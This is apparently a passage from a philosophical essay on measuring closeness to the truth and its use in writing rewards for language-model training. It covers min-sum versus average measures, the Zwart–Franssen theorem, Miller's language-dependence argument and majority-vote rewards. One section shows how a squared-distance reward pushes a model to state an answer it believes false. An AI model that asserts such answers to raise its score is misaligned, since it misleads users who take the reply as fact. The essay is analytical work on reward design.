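The user chooses the weights γ and γ′. If both are ½, "cold and dry" scores ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 5/12, or about 0.54, and "cold, dry and still" scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 3/12, or about 0.63. The vaguer forecast is now closer to the truth, as it is by average distance, and the order changes only if γ′ is more than twice γ. "Any weather at all" scores 0.5, which is closer than either forecast. An extra false claim can therefore improve or worsen a forecast's score, depending on two weights that have no obvious values.

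Niiniluoto drew up 13 conditions that a measure of truthlikeness should satisfy. According to Kuipers, min-sum satisfies all of them, though three only for some weights, while the average clearly fails two and partly fails another. This is weak evidence for min-sum, since Niiniluoto invented it and also wrote the list. Kuipers objects that min-sum adds two different kinds of quantity, a distance and a ratio of sums of distances. He also objects that the average ignores how many states an answer allows, so an answer that allows two equally distant states gets the same score as an answer that allows only one of them.

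One of Kuipers's three alternatives subtracts the average distance from 1 and divides the result by the number of allowed states. "Cold and dry" then has a closeness of about 0.08, and "cold, dry and still" has 0, which seems the right order. But dividing by the number of states penalises vagueness very heavily. The true forecast "hot" gets only 0.17, while "cold, dry and windy", which is wrong about two of the three features, gets 0.33.

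A more systematic argument for the average starts from general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents three that Oddie proposed:

- **Uniform distance.** If all the states that an answer allows are equally far from the truth, the answer is at that distance too.
- **Pareto.** Replacing an allowed state with one that is at least as close to the truth never makes the answer worse.
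- **Difference.** The effect of such a replacement depends only on the distances of the two states and on how many states the answer allows.

Oddie proved that only the average satisfies all three, if every state counts equally. To see why, suppose an answer allows two states that each contain one mistake, so the answer is at distance 1. If we replace them, one at a time, with states that contain two mistakes, the answer must end up at distance 2. Each replacement has the same effect, by the difference principle, so each must add a half. After the first replacement, the answer allows one state at distance 1 and one at distance 2, and its own distance is 1.5, the average.

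Min-sum violates the uniform distance principle. If the question is only about heat and rain, and the day is hot and rainy, "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each contain one mistake and score 1, but min-sum gives "one or the other" a score of 1.5. Niiniluoto would accept this, because he counts vagueness against an answer, as he did when comparing "cold or still" with "cold". The three principles are a good argument for the average only if one already thinks that vagueness should not count against an answer in itself.

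### Must the stronger of two truths be closer?

The most common objection to the average is that it violates a principle about true answers. Popper held that if two answers are true and one entails the other, the stronger one is closer to the truth. Oddie calls this the value of content for truths. Min-sum satisfies it as long as the sum has some weight, because true answers all have a minimum of 0 and ruling out a false possibility always reduces the sum.

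The average violates it for the same pair of true answers as Cevolani and Festa's measure does, "hot or dry" and the weaker "hot or dry or windy". The average distance is 1.5 for the first and about 1.43 for the second. The weaker answer allows one extra state, "cold, rainy and windy", which contains just one mistake and so lowers the average. By this measure, a person who starts with the weaker answer and learns that the stronger one is true moves further from the truth, despite gaining true information.

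The violation arises with true answers that contain false alternatives. Cevolani and Festa prove that their measure, and therefore the average, satisfies the principle for forecasts that list only true features, so "hot and rainy" beats "hot". The principle also holds for "or" statements in which every alternative is true, so "hot" beats "hot or rainy".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the principle itself may be wrong. The false answers "10 to 20 planets", "11 to 20 planets" and so on, up to "20 planets", get steadily stronger and seem to get further from the truth. Adding the correct number as an alternative to each gives "8, or 10 to 20", "8, or 11 to 20" and so on, up to "8 or 20". These answers also get steadily stronger, but they are all true. The encyclopedia argues that it would be odd if they moved steadily closer to the truth while their false counterparts moved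 steadily away. The same seems to happen if the added number is 9 instead of 8, which makes every answer false.

This casts doubt on Popper's principle, but it supports the average less than one might expect. The average distance of the true answers rises from about 6.4 for "8, or 10 to 20" to 8.4 for "8, or 17 to 20". It then falls to 6 for "8 or 20", which is better than the first answer's score. That last result is hard to call absurd, because "8 or 20" allows only one wrong number. Neither the average nor min-sum, which improves at every step, matches the judgement the encyclopedia recommends.

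Part of the dispute is about method. Tichý gave most weight to judgements about simple cases, while Popper and Miller distrusted such judgements and gave more weight to general principles. Niiniluoto wanted to use each to adjust the other. Oddie later showed that what one demands of true answers can restrict how one ranks false ones, so a principle about true answers can matter to developers choosing a reward for false ones.

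### The Zwart–Franssen theorem

Both sides in this dispute have a point, since it seems good for an answer to be informative and for the possibilities it leaves open to resemble the truth. In *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, Zwart and Franssen (2007) turned each consideration into a ranking and asked whether any general procedure could combine the two fairly.

The content ranking places answer A at least as high as answer B if B allows every state that A allows, except possibly the true one. The likeness ranking, which is essentially Hilpinen's, places A at least as high as B if A's best states are at least as good as B's and A's worst are no worse. Both rankings place longer lists of true features higher, but they order lists of false features in opposite ways. From best to worst, the content ranking gives "cold, dry and still", "cold and dry", and "cold", and the likeness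 ranking reverses this order.

To study how such rankings might be combined, Zwart and Franssen borrowed a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow considered procedures that turn the preferences of several voters into one collective ranking. In the application to truthlikeness, the content and likeness rankings take the place of two voters. The procedure may use only the positions of the answers in these rankings, not what the answers say, and it must treat identical patterns identically. It should also meet three conditions:

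- **Unanimity.** If both rankings place A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of A and B depends only on how the two rankings order A and B, not on any other answer.
- **Non-dictatorship.** Neither ranking always gets its way whenever it places one answer above another.

Independence would also matter in training, because without it, adding a third answer to the group could change which of the first two the judge prefers.

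Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all three conditions when there are at least three options. His theorem doesn't settle the question about truthlikeness, because it assumes that voters can have any combination of preferences, and some combinations of content and likeness rankings are impossible. For example, if three answers rank A, B, C by content, they cannot rank C, A, B by likeness. Zwart and Franssen therefore proved a new version that uses only the possible combinations. In their version, any procedure that meets the unanimity and independence conditions must let one of the two rankings dictate the result.

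The content and likeness rankings can't be reconciled by calling two answers equal whenever the rankings disagree about them. Suppose the question is only about heat and rain, and the day is hot and rainy. Let A be "cold and dry", B "cold or rainy" and C "cold or dry". From best to worst, the order is A, B, C by content and B, C, A by likeness. The rankings disagree about A and B, and about A and C, so A would equal both B and C, which makes B equal to C. But both rankings place B above C, so by unanimity B must rank above C.

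The procedure therefore has to favor one ranking when the two directly conflict. Because it uses only positions, favoring content in one direct conflict means favoring content in all of them, and the same goes for likeness. Zwart and Franssen then go through the cases in which one ranking places one answer above another and the other ranking ties them. In every consistent case, the ranking that prevails in direct conflicts is a dictator.

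The theorem rules out a fair, general rule for combining the two rankings by position alone, but it still allows a rule that deliberately lets one ranking dominate. Burger and Heidema use likeness first and let content order some of the pairs that likeness leaves unranked, while Zwart's earlier proposal does the reverse. The theorem also allows different combinations for different purposes, which Zwart and Franssen find most promising. They imagine a classroom with 21 students, all female. "Twenty students" is closer to the truth than "nineteen students". But "nineteen students, all female" may be a better answer than "twenty students, all male", depending on why someone wants to know.

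The theorem need not apply to numerical measures, because they use more than positions. The simple version of min-sum agrees with content in ranking "cold, dry and still" ahead of "cold and dry". When "cold, dry and still" is compared with "cold, and either rainy and windy or dry and still", the specific forecast again ranks higher on content and the vaguer one on likeness, but min-sum puts the vaguer one closer to the truth, at 2.5 against 3. Its results can differ between the two conflicts because it uses the sizes of the distances. Zwart and Franssen report, without giving the proof, that content determines the result whenever the weights make min-sum treat identical patterns identically.

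The weights also determine which answer counts as the worst. Zwart had earlier used this question to distinguish the likeness and content approaches. For a supporter of likeness, the worst forecast is the one that is wrong about everything, "cold, dry and still". For a supporter of content, it is the least informative false forecast, "anything but hot, rainy and windy". Niiniluoto's formula ranks the first as worst if γ′ is less than two thirds of γ, and the second as worst if γ′ is more than four thirds of γ. In *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness* (2003), Niiniluoto accepts Zwart's observation that the formula can produce either kind of ranking.

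### Two replies and the cost of combining

Schurz and Weingartner replied in 2010 that the conflict comes from describing an answer as a set of possible states, and they prefer to describe it as a collection of relevant consequences. "Cold, dry and still" then consists of three false claims, and "cold and dry" of two. On this view, the longer forecast has more false content and no more true content, so it is worse by both content and likeness, and no voting procedure is needed to reconcile the two.

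This deals well with lists of features, but it depends on having a satisfactory rule for which consequences are relevant. Cevolani and Festa's measure also counts consequences, yet it violates Popper's principle for true answers, so describing answers as collections of claims does not by itself guarantee that more true information always improves the score. Schurz and Weingartner make a stronger objection when they say that there are many ways to extend distances to incomplete answers and "apparently no objective way to decide between them".

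Oddie instead objected that Zwart and Franssen's definitions of the two approaches exclude the best-known example of each. Their content ranking places some false theories above others, which Popper's original definition never does. Their likeness ranking conflicts with Tichý's average. For example, it places "8 or 20 planets" above "3 to 21 planets" because the furthest number in the first answer is 12 away from the true number, 8, and the furthest in the second is 13 away. The average distances are 6 and about 5.6, so Tichý's average reverses the order.

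Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, used broader definitions and concluded instead that the approaches are compatible, "but only just", and that combining them has an unacceptable consequence. For content, he required only that the stronger of two truths be closer to the truth. For likeness in its strong form, he required the three principles that single out the average. A measure can satisfy all these requirements, but it can then never place a false answer closer to the truth than a true one, even a true one as uninformative as "any weather at all".

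"Hot, rainy and still" is a false complete answer, so "anything but hot, rainy and still" is true. It is also stronger than "any weather at all", so by Popper's principle it must be closer to the truth. Removing one state from a list lowers the average distance only if that state is further away than the average, so "hot, rainy and still" must be further from the truth than "any weather at all". The same argument applies to every other false complete answer. A false incomplete answer allows only false states, so its average distance must also be greater than that of "any weather at all", the weakest truth.

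With ordinary distances this cannot happen, because "hot, rainy and still" is at distance 1 and "any weather at all" is at 1.5. One way to satisfy all the requirements is to put every false complete answer at distance 1, however many mistakes it contains. Every false answer then has an average distance of 1, so "nine planets" is no better than "nine billion planets". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this extends the ranking Popper started with.

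Anyone who wants to rank false answers and place some of them above uninformative truths must therefore give up some principle. The average violates Popper's principle that the stronger of two truths is always closer to the truth. Min-sum satisfies that principle but violates the uniform distance and difference principles, so two equally bad alternatives score worse than one. Oddie thinks that rejecting the likeness principles leaves too little to determine what closeness to the truth is, because many different measures meet the demands of content alone.

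## Whether the ranking survives a change of description

Any method of scoring vague answers needs distances between complete ones. In the weather example, we got those distances by counting mistakes about heat, rain and wind. David Miller objected in 1974 that this count depends on the words we use for the weather. If we describe the same eight states in different words, the forecast that had one mistake has three, and the forecast that had three has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most powerful argument against the likeness approach.

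### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

Miller keeps the word "hot" but replaces "rainy" and "windy" with two invented words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. On a hot, rainy and windy day, the whole truth in Miller's vocabulary is "hot, minnesotan, arizonan".

The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" is wrong only about the heat. In Miller's vocabulary it becomes "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", because cold with rain is not minnesotan and cold with wind is not arizonan. All three parts of that description are wrong. "Cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, minnesotan, arizonan", which is wrong only about the heat. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) gives the count for all eight forecasts.

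| Forecast | Mistakes about heat, rain and wind | The same forecast in Miller's words | Mistakes in Miller's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 1 | Hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | 1 | Hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, still | 2 | Hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
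| Cold, rainy, still | 2 | Cold, not minnesotan, arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The totals change for only two forecasts, but this affects 11 of the 21 possible pairs of wrong forecasts. Seven pairs reverse their order, and four change from a tie to a ranking or from a ranking to a tie. Scores that count atomic claims have the same problem. The share of true claims in "cold, rainy and windy" falls from two thirds to zero when the description changes.

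Someone who grew up with Miller's words could object that ours are built out of his, just as we might object that his are built out of ours. In Miller's vocabulary, "rainy" means "hot if and only if minnesotan", and "windy" means "hot if and only if arizonan". For example, a cold, dry day is minnesotan but not hot, so the definition correctly classes it as not rainy. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so logic alone favours neither vocabulary. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2008), a reply to one of Miller's critics, compares this to the choice in mathematics between basing the theory of ordering on "less than" and defining "less than or equal to" from it, or doing the reverse. Nothing important depends on that choice.

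Someone could define three features that produce any rearrangement of the seven wrong forecasts. A distance measure that gave the same result in every vocabulary would therefore have to put all seven at the same distance from the truth. Binary rewards already do this, so Miller's argument doesn't affect them, but it does affect any reward that gives some wrong answers more credit than others.

### Revenue, cost and profit

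In 1975 Miller gave a version of the argument for quantities, which is harder to dismiss as a trick with odd words like "minnesotan". Suppose a firm's revenue and cost last year were both 10 million. Analyst A estimates them at 11 and 9, and analyst B at 12 and 12. The table also shows what their estimates imply for the firm's profit and for revenue minus 1.2 times cost, which is the profit the firm would have made if costs had been a fifth higher.

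| Quantity | True value | Analyst A | Analyst B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 10 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Profit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Revenue − 1.2 × cost | −2 | 0.2 | −2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

A is closer on revenue and cost, but B is closer on the other two quantities. A's errors go in opposite directions, so they add up when we subtract cost from revenue, while B's mostly cancel. B is right that the firm broke even and would have lost money if its costs had been a fifth higher. A's figures imply a profit in both cases.

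The two pairs of quantities contain the same information, because each pair can be calculated from the other. Given the two profit figures, cost is five times their difference, and revenue is profit plus cost. For A, this gives a cost of 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 and a revenue of 2 + 9 = 11.

Popper remarked that one is tempted to say the result shows "that physics is tottering" (quoted in Eyre, 2023, *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*). He was sure it was not, but he knew of no general way to avoid the problem. He also wrote that such a reversal is always possible when one theory is more accurate than another on at least two quantities. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, claims only that it is often possible, and some comparisons are harder to reverse. If A had estimated 11 and 11, both of B's errors would be exactly twice A's, and no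 weighted sum or difference of revenue and cost could put B ahead. "Nine planets" also stays closer to the truth than "nine billion" under most changes of description. This holds whether we compare the numbers, their squares or their logarithms, because nine lies between eight and nine billion.

The ranking can also reverse with ordinary quantities. Eyre discusses another of Miller's examples, which describes a 34-by-23 rectangle by its area and perimeter instead of its sides. If one answer is 35 by 24 and another is 36 by 21.5, the first is closer on both sides. But the true area is 782 and the true perimeter is 114. The first answer implies 840 and 118, while the second implies 774 and 115, which is closer on both measures.

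Fitelson extends the argument to degrees of confidence. The philosopher James Joyce had argued that anyone whose confidences break the laws of probability could adopt more accurate ones that obey them, whatever the truth turns out to be. Fitelson considers a person who is 50% confident in a statement and 25% confident in its denial. By squared error, confidences of 62.5% and 37.5% are more accurate whether the statement is true or false. Fitelson then converts each pair of confidences into a new pair of numbers, from which one can recover the confidences. Measured on the new numbers, the 50% and 25% confidences are more accurate in both cases. One can object that the conversion is not linear, so an estimate that is a probability-weighted average need not remain one after conversion. Joyce could not use this objection, because he denied that his estimates were averages of that kind.

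### Weighting errors by their uncertainty

Eyre thinks that the paradox arises from ignoring uncertainty. Scientists call a prediction close to a measurement if the two differ by no more than their uncertainties would lead one to expect. Eyre therefore replaces simple differences with a distance that uses the covariance, a table of how large the errors in each quantity tend to be and how strongly they go together. If e is the list of errors and C is the covariance, the squared distance is

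d² = eᵀC⁻¹e

A linear change of description multiplies the errors by a matrix B, so e becomes Be and C becomes BCBᵀ. The two changes cancel, so d² stays the same.

Suppose the two analysts' errors in revenue and cost are independent and typically about 1. A's squared distance is then 1² + 1² = 2, and B's is 2² + 2² = 8. Calculating with the two profit figures also gives 2 and 8. B's small error of 0.4 now counts heavily because the two profit figures are so closely related that their errors should be almost equal. It would be unusual to get one exactly right and miss the other by 0.4.

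But the ranking now depends on the covariance. A firm that sells more usually has higher revenue and higher costs, so errors in the two may well be positively correlated. If the correlation is above 0.6, B is closer to the truth than A. At 0.9, the squared distances are 20 for A and about 4.2 for B.

Eyre finds the same thing with the weather. He turns each feature into a number, such as 1 for hot and −1 for cold, and multiplies heat by rain to represent "minnesotan". If the uncertainties about heat, rain and wind are equal and independent, "cold, rainy and windy" gets a penalty of 4 in both vocabularies, and "cold, dry and still" gets 12. But he acknowledges that a different covariance would make Miller's ranking the right one, so the ranking now depends on the choice of covariance instead of the choice of features.

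That is still progress, because one can estimate a covariance from data, but it is less useful for someone writing a reward. The reference answer to a mathematics question and the model's answer are both exact, so there is no measurement uncertainty to use. Eyre agrees that his measure breaks down in this case, which he considers irrelevant to science but which is common in training. Developers could instead use the typical pattern of the model's errors, but they would have to update it as training changed those errors.

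### Are some features more real than others?

Another reply is that some descriptions fit nature better than others. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" name real properties, while "minnesotan" groups together unlike kinds of weather. The philosopher David Armstrong held that we have to learn from developed science which properties are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that our best guess is the basic terms of fundamental physics, such as mass, or something more abstract. But "rain" and "revenue" are not terms of fundamental physics either. The reply might justify a reward for answers about particles, but it wouldn't help with the rectangle, whose sides aren't obviously more real than its area.

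The encyclopedia adds that someone who doesn't know which features are real can't be sure that learning a fact favours the forecast that got it right. Suppose we learn only that the day is rainy, and we want to compare "cold, rainy and windy" with "cold, dry and windy". If heat, rain and wind are the right features, the first forecast must be closer to the truth, because the two differ only about rain. If Miller's features are the right ones, it need not be. On a hot, rainy and windy day, the first forecast makes three mistakes in Miller's words and the second makes two.

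As a remedy, the encyclopedia suggests looking for evidence about which features are real, such as whether they enter into causal relations. One could then assign a probability to each candidate set of features and average the distances, weighted by those probabilities. Someone writing a reward would have to do this for every subject the model answers questions about, and I know of no developer who could supply the probabilities.

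### Do the two vocabularies make the same claims?

Tichý and Oddie deny that Miller's sentences translate the original ones. As the encyclopedia presents their argument, two states of the weather are neighbours if they differ on only one feature. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours. Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", differ on all three features, so they are not neighbours. If both translations were correct, the same two states would be both neighbours and not neighbours. At least one translation must therefore be wrong, and Miller has not shown that the same forecast can be at two distances from the same truth.

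The argument assumes that being neighbours is part of what makes the states what they are. Miller can reply that each list of features has its own neighbour relation, and that two states can stand in one relation without standing in the other. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller’s Translation Invariance Demand)*, defends Tichý but sees why people find his claim hard to believe, because whichever vocabulary we use for a hot, rainy and windy day, the air molecules move quickly and drops of water fall from the sky.

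Raclavský prefers to compare the concepts that make up each claim. In a later paper, *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, he argues against Miller that if "minnesotan" is defined in terms of "hot" and "rainy", we should translate it back into those terms before counting mistakes, and the ranking never changes. If "minnesotan" is instead a basic concept, the translations fail, and there is no single forecast whose rank could change. This shows that one framework never gives two rankings, but it doesn't answer Miller's question of which concepts to treat as basic.

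Refusing to translate between descriptions would seriously handicap a reward. An analyst who reports revenue of 12 and profit of 0 gives an accountant the same information as one who reports revenue of 12 and cost of 12. A judge who treated these as different claims would have no common standard for scoring them. The same problem would arise in physics, since classical mechanics can be formulated with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities.

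Peter Gärdenfors's work on conceptual spaces offers a way to exclude "minnesotan" without denying that it can be translated. He proposes that genuine properties correspond to convex regions of a space of qualities, where anything between two members of a region also belongs to it. On the cube of weather states, "rainy" picks out a convex region but "minnesotan" does not. The states "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, dry, windy" are both minnesotan, but "cold, rainy, windy", which lies between them, is not.

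We have to choose the space before we can apply the test. On a cube built from Miller's features, "minnesotan" passes and "rainy" fails. Gärdenfors supports his proposal with linguistic and psychological evidence, so a developer could build the space from people's judgements of similarity. The reward would then measure closeness as people see it, which may be good enough for the weather. The test would still not settle the analysts' dispute, because linear changes of description keep straight lines straight. A region that is convex on a graph of revenue and cost is therefore also convex on a graph of the two profit figures.

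### Letting the purpose choose the features

The purpose of a question can determine which analyst's estimates to prefer. An official who taxes firms on their revenue should prefer A's. A lender who wants to know whether the firm could survive higher costs should prefer B's. Eyre likewise holds that when one theory is closer on some quantities and another on others, the choice depends on how people will use the predictions.

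The wording of a question doesn't always show what the answer will be used for. Asking for revenue and cost gets the same information as asking for revenue and profit. Someone writing a reward therefore has to specify which errors matter and how much, as well as what the answer should contain. This is feasible for a narrow task such as assessing loans, but much harder for a general-purpose model, because the judge usually can't tell whether a question about a firm came from a tax official or a lender.

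Developers can also stipulate the features, as they do whenever they write a rubric. Raclavský's account supports this by treating closeness as a function of the answer, the truth and the system of concepts. "Cold, rainy and windy" can then be close to the truth in one system and far from it in another without contradiction. Miloš Taliga, who sides with Miller, objected that such a measure is not objective. Raclavský replied that a function of three things is as objective as any other function.

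Raclavský is right that stipulating which concepts to use removes the contradiction, but anyone who does this accepts Miller's main point, that how close an answer is to the truth depends on more than the answer and the truth. Raclavský compares choosing concepts to choosing between metres and yards, and thinks it absurd to demand the same number in both. But changing to Miller's vocabulary reverses rankings, whereas changing units never alters which of two distances is shorter.

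The concession is a problem for philosophers who want closeness to the truth to explain scientific progress, since a new theory could be an advance in one set of concepts and a step back in another. Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, still counted approximation to the truth among the problems that Popper's followers had not clearly solved. Developers can accept the concession more easily, because their ranking only has to suit their purpose, not hold in every vocabulary. But they should choose the features before they see the answers, since anyone who chooses afterwards can often make either answer rank higher.

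Developers can also check whether a preference pair keeps its order under other reasonable descriptions. If a firm's revenue and cost were both 10, its profit was zero. Estimates of 11 for both are a safe choice over estimates of 12 for both, because they are closer on revenue and cost and also give the correct profit. Estimates of 11 for revenue and 9 for cost are also closer on those two figures than 12 and 12, but they give a profit of 2, while 12 and 12 gives the correct profit. A developer who can't say whether revenue or profit matters more has no good reason to mark either of those two answers as better.

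## Judging closeness without knowing the true answer

Once developers have chosen which features matter and how to measure the distance between answers, a judge still has to work out how far an answer is from the truth, which seems to require knowing the truth. The philosopher Larry Laudan was among those who raised the old dilemma that closeness is either unnecessary or impossible to measure. Elsewhere he dismissed talk of verisimilitude as "so much mumbo jumbo" (quoted in Niiniluoto, *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*).

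Closeness can be useful in training even when the developer knows the true answer. For example, a developer who knows that there are eight planets still has to decide how to score a model that answers "nine". Closeness is much harder to judge when nobody knows the answer.

We can know part of the truth without knowing all of it, but learning part of it is not guaranteed to bring our beliefs closer to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, and then learns that there are more than 7. They now believe that there are 100, and the average distance of their belief from the true number, 8, rises from 46.5 to 92. A model can go wrong in the same way, by ruling out 7 for a good reason and settling on 100.

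We often estimate quantities we can't observe. Nobody can see a coin's tendency to land heads, and no number of tosses settles it for certain. But someone who starts with no view about the coin and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses can reasonably estimate the tendency at about 0.6. Perhaps a judge can estimate how close an answer is to the truth in the same way.

### Expected truthlikeness

Niiniluoto worked out this idea in 1977. The expected truthlikeness of an answer is its average closeness to the truth, weighted by how probable each possible truth is:

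ETL(A | e) = Σᵢ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e)

Here A is the answer, e is the evidence, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the complete answers that might be true. TL(A | Cᵢ) is how close A would be to the truth if Cᵢ were true, and P(Cᵢ | e) is the probability of Cᵢ given the evidence. The judge multiplies the two for each possible truth and adds up the results. Using distance instead of closeness gives an expected distance, where lower is better.

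The formula answers the dilemma because it uses only a distance measure and some probabilities, both of which the judge has. For Niiniluoto, a new theory is real progress if it is closer to the truth than the old one, and apparent progress if its expected closeness is higher. Critics complained that estimates of closeness aren't objective, since they change with the evidence. He replied that every claim about the world depends on fallible evidence, including the claim that a theory is true.

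That is a fair reply for scientists, who keep collecting evidence. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple setting where the question is which kinds of things exist. In that setting, estimated closeness converges on actual closeness, provided that every existing kind eventually turns up in the evidence. A judge in a training run has no such guarantee. It usually gets a question and a few answers and has to score them at once, and training then raises the estimated closeness whether or not the actual closeness rises too.

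### Paying for an answer known to be false

Suppose the answer to a question is a whole number, and a judge thinks it is 1 with probability 0.4, 7 with probability 0.3, and 8 with probability 0.3. The table compares four answers under three scoring rules.

| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
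| 7 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 19.9 |

A judge might give the true answer a 0.4 probability of being 1, 0.3 of being 7 and 0.3 of being 8. A reward for exact matches then favours 1, the most probable answer. A reward based on absolute distance favours 7, which has the smallest expected distance from the truth (0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.7). Squared distance penalises large errors more heavily, so it favours the whole number nearest the probability-weighted average of the possible answers. That average is 4.9, so the best answer is 5, although the judge is certain that 5 is false.

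The same incentive exists when the developers know the correct answer and only the model is uncertain. A model with these probabilities that learns to maximise its score under squared distance will answer 5. Whether this is dishonest depends on how people understand the answer. "My best estimate is about 5" is a reasonable way to report an average, but the model has every reason to think that "The answer is 5" is false. Users who ask a factual question will normally take the reply as a statement of fact.

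Absolute distance solves the problem for single numbers, because some answer with a positive probability always does at least as well as any answer the judge has ruled out. But the problem returns when an answer has several parts. Suppose a judge thinks that tomorrow's weather will be "hot, rainy, still", "hot, dry, windy" or "cold, rainy, windy", each with probability one third. Hot, rainy and windy are each two-thirds likely, and the forecast "hot, rainy, windy" is certain to contain exactly one mistake. Each of the three possible forecasts has a one-third chance of being right and otherwise contains two mistakes, so its expected number of mistakes is 1.33. A reward based on the number of mistakes therefore favours "hot, rainy, windy", even though the judge has ruled it out.

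An honest model might answer "1, 7 or 8", which the judge knows to be true. If we score incomplete answers by average distance, this answer's expected distance is the average of 3.9, 2.7 and 3.1, or about 3.2. That is worse than answering 7, and slightly worse than answering 5. An average is never lower than the lowest number in it, so under this measure listing the possibilities never beats the best single guess. Developers could also ask the model to state its probabilities, but then they would need a rule for scoring those.

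### When the judge doesn't need exact probabilities

A small error in the probabilities can change the best answer. If the probability of 1 were slightly above 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best answer by absolute distance would be 1 instead of 7. Many comparisons between two wrong answers are much less sensitive to such errors. For example, 10 is closer than 20 whether the truth is 1, 7 or 8. A judge who knew only that the true number was below 15 could rank them correctly.

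This seems to me the best answer to Laudan's dilemma as it applies to training.

A judge can often tell that one answer is further off than another without knowing the true answer. Developers can therefore keep only the preference pairs whose order holds for every answer the judge thinks could be true. But the remaining pairs will tend to be easy ones, such as "nine" and "nine billion", and the model may have little left to learn from them.

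A judge who asks only which of two answers is more likely to be closer to the truth also avoids some of the problems with squared distance. In the example, 5 is closer than 7 only if the truth is 1, so 7 is closer with probability 0.6. The judge picks 7, however heavily the developers want to punish large errors. This method still fails in the weather example, where the impossible forecast is closer to the truth than each of the possible ones with probability two thirds.

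### Possible truths that the judge hasn't considered

Niiniluoto's formula needs a probability for every possible truth. Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, objects that scientists rarely have all these probabilities. For example, they may model the relation between a tropical storm's air pressure and its maximum wind speed as a straight line while knowing the true relation is curved, and nobody can list every curve it might be. A judge of model answers has the same problem. If the true answer in the example above is 30, all the expected distances in the table are misleading.

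Vassend suggests reading a hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. This makes sense even when all of them are false, and it is what a judge comparing two wrong answers needs to know. But he also shows that a standard way of weighing evidence, preferring the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, can favour one that is further from the truth. Under common assumptions about measurement error, this method picks the hypothesis with the smallest squared error, which may not be the closest by the measure that matters.

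Suppose one rule for predicting wind speed is out by 2 metres per second in each of four storms, while another is exact in three storms and out by 3.5 in the fourth. The squared errors add up to 16 for the first rule and 12.25 for the second, so the second does better by that measure. An engineer who wants a building to survive the worst case should still prefer the first, because its largest error is smaller. More data of the same kind won't help, because a rule can have the smallest sum of squared errors without having the smallest maximum error.

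### When most samples share an error

When a question has no recorded answer, developers often ask the model the question many times and treat how often it gives an answer as a sign of how likely that answer is to be right. Test-time reinforcement learning also uses this frequency to train the model, giving the most common answer a reward of 1 and all others 0.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how rewarding the majority answer fails. Suppose that 18 of 32 responses share one incorrect answer, 10 give the correct answer, and 4 give other incorrect answers. Majority voting rewards the 18 and gives the 10 correct responses nothing. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

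A closeness score based on the same votes would not help. Suppose the correct answer is 8, and of 32 responses, 10 say 8, 18 say 12 and 4 say 7. If we treat the vote shares as probabilities, the expected distance is about 1.9 for 12, 2.4 for 8 and 3.1 for 7. The score therefore ranks 12 first, even though it is the furthest from the correct answer.

This happens with any ordinary distance when more than half of the samples agree. Any other answer is further from each majority sample than the majority answer is, by the full distance between the two answers. It can be closer to each remaining sample by at most that same distance, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Since the majority samples outnumber the rest, the majority answer has the lowest expected distance. The triangle inequality doesn't hold for squared distance, which is lowest on average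 here for 10, the mean of the samples. 10 is closer to the truth than 12 although no sample gave it, but this is luck, because the mean would have been further from the truth than the majority answer if the majority had been right.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often majority rewards were accurate while a small model trained on questions from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 94.67% at the start and 94.21% at the end. In the last stretch of training, 82% of the errors were rewards for incorrect answers. Overall accuracy can be fairly high even when the majority answer is wrong, because wrong answers outside the majority correctly get zero. If 10 of 32 responses shared one wrong answer and the other 22 were all wrong in different ways, 69% of the rewards would be accurate, but the only answer rewarded would be false.

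To fix this, they train a second model, the rectifier, on separate questions with known answers. The training gives extra weight to cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. The rectifier then checks the most common answer to each new question and, if it rejects that answer, the second most common. If it accepts neither, every response gets zero reward.

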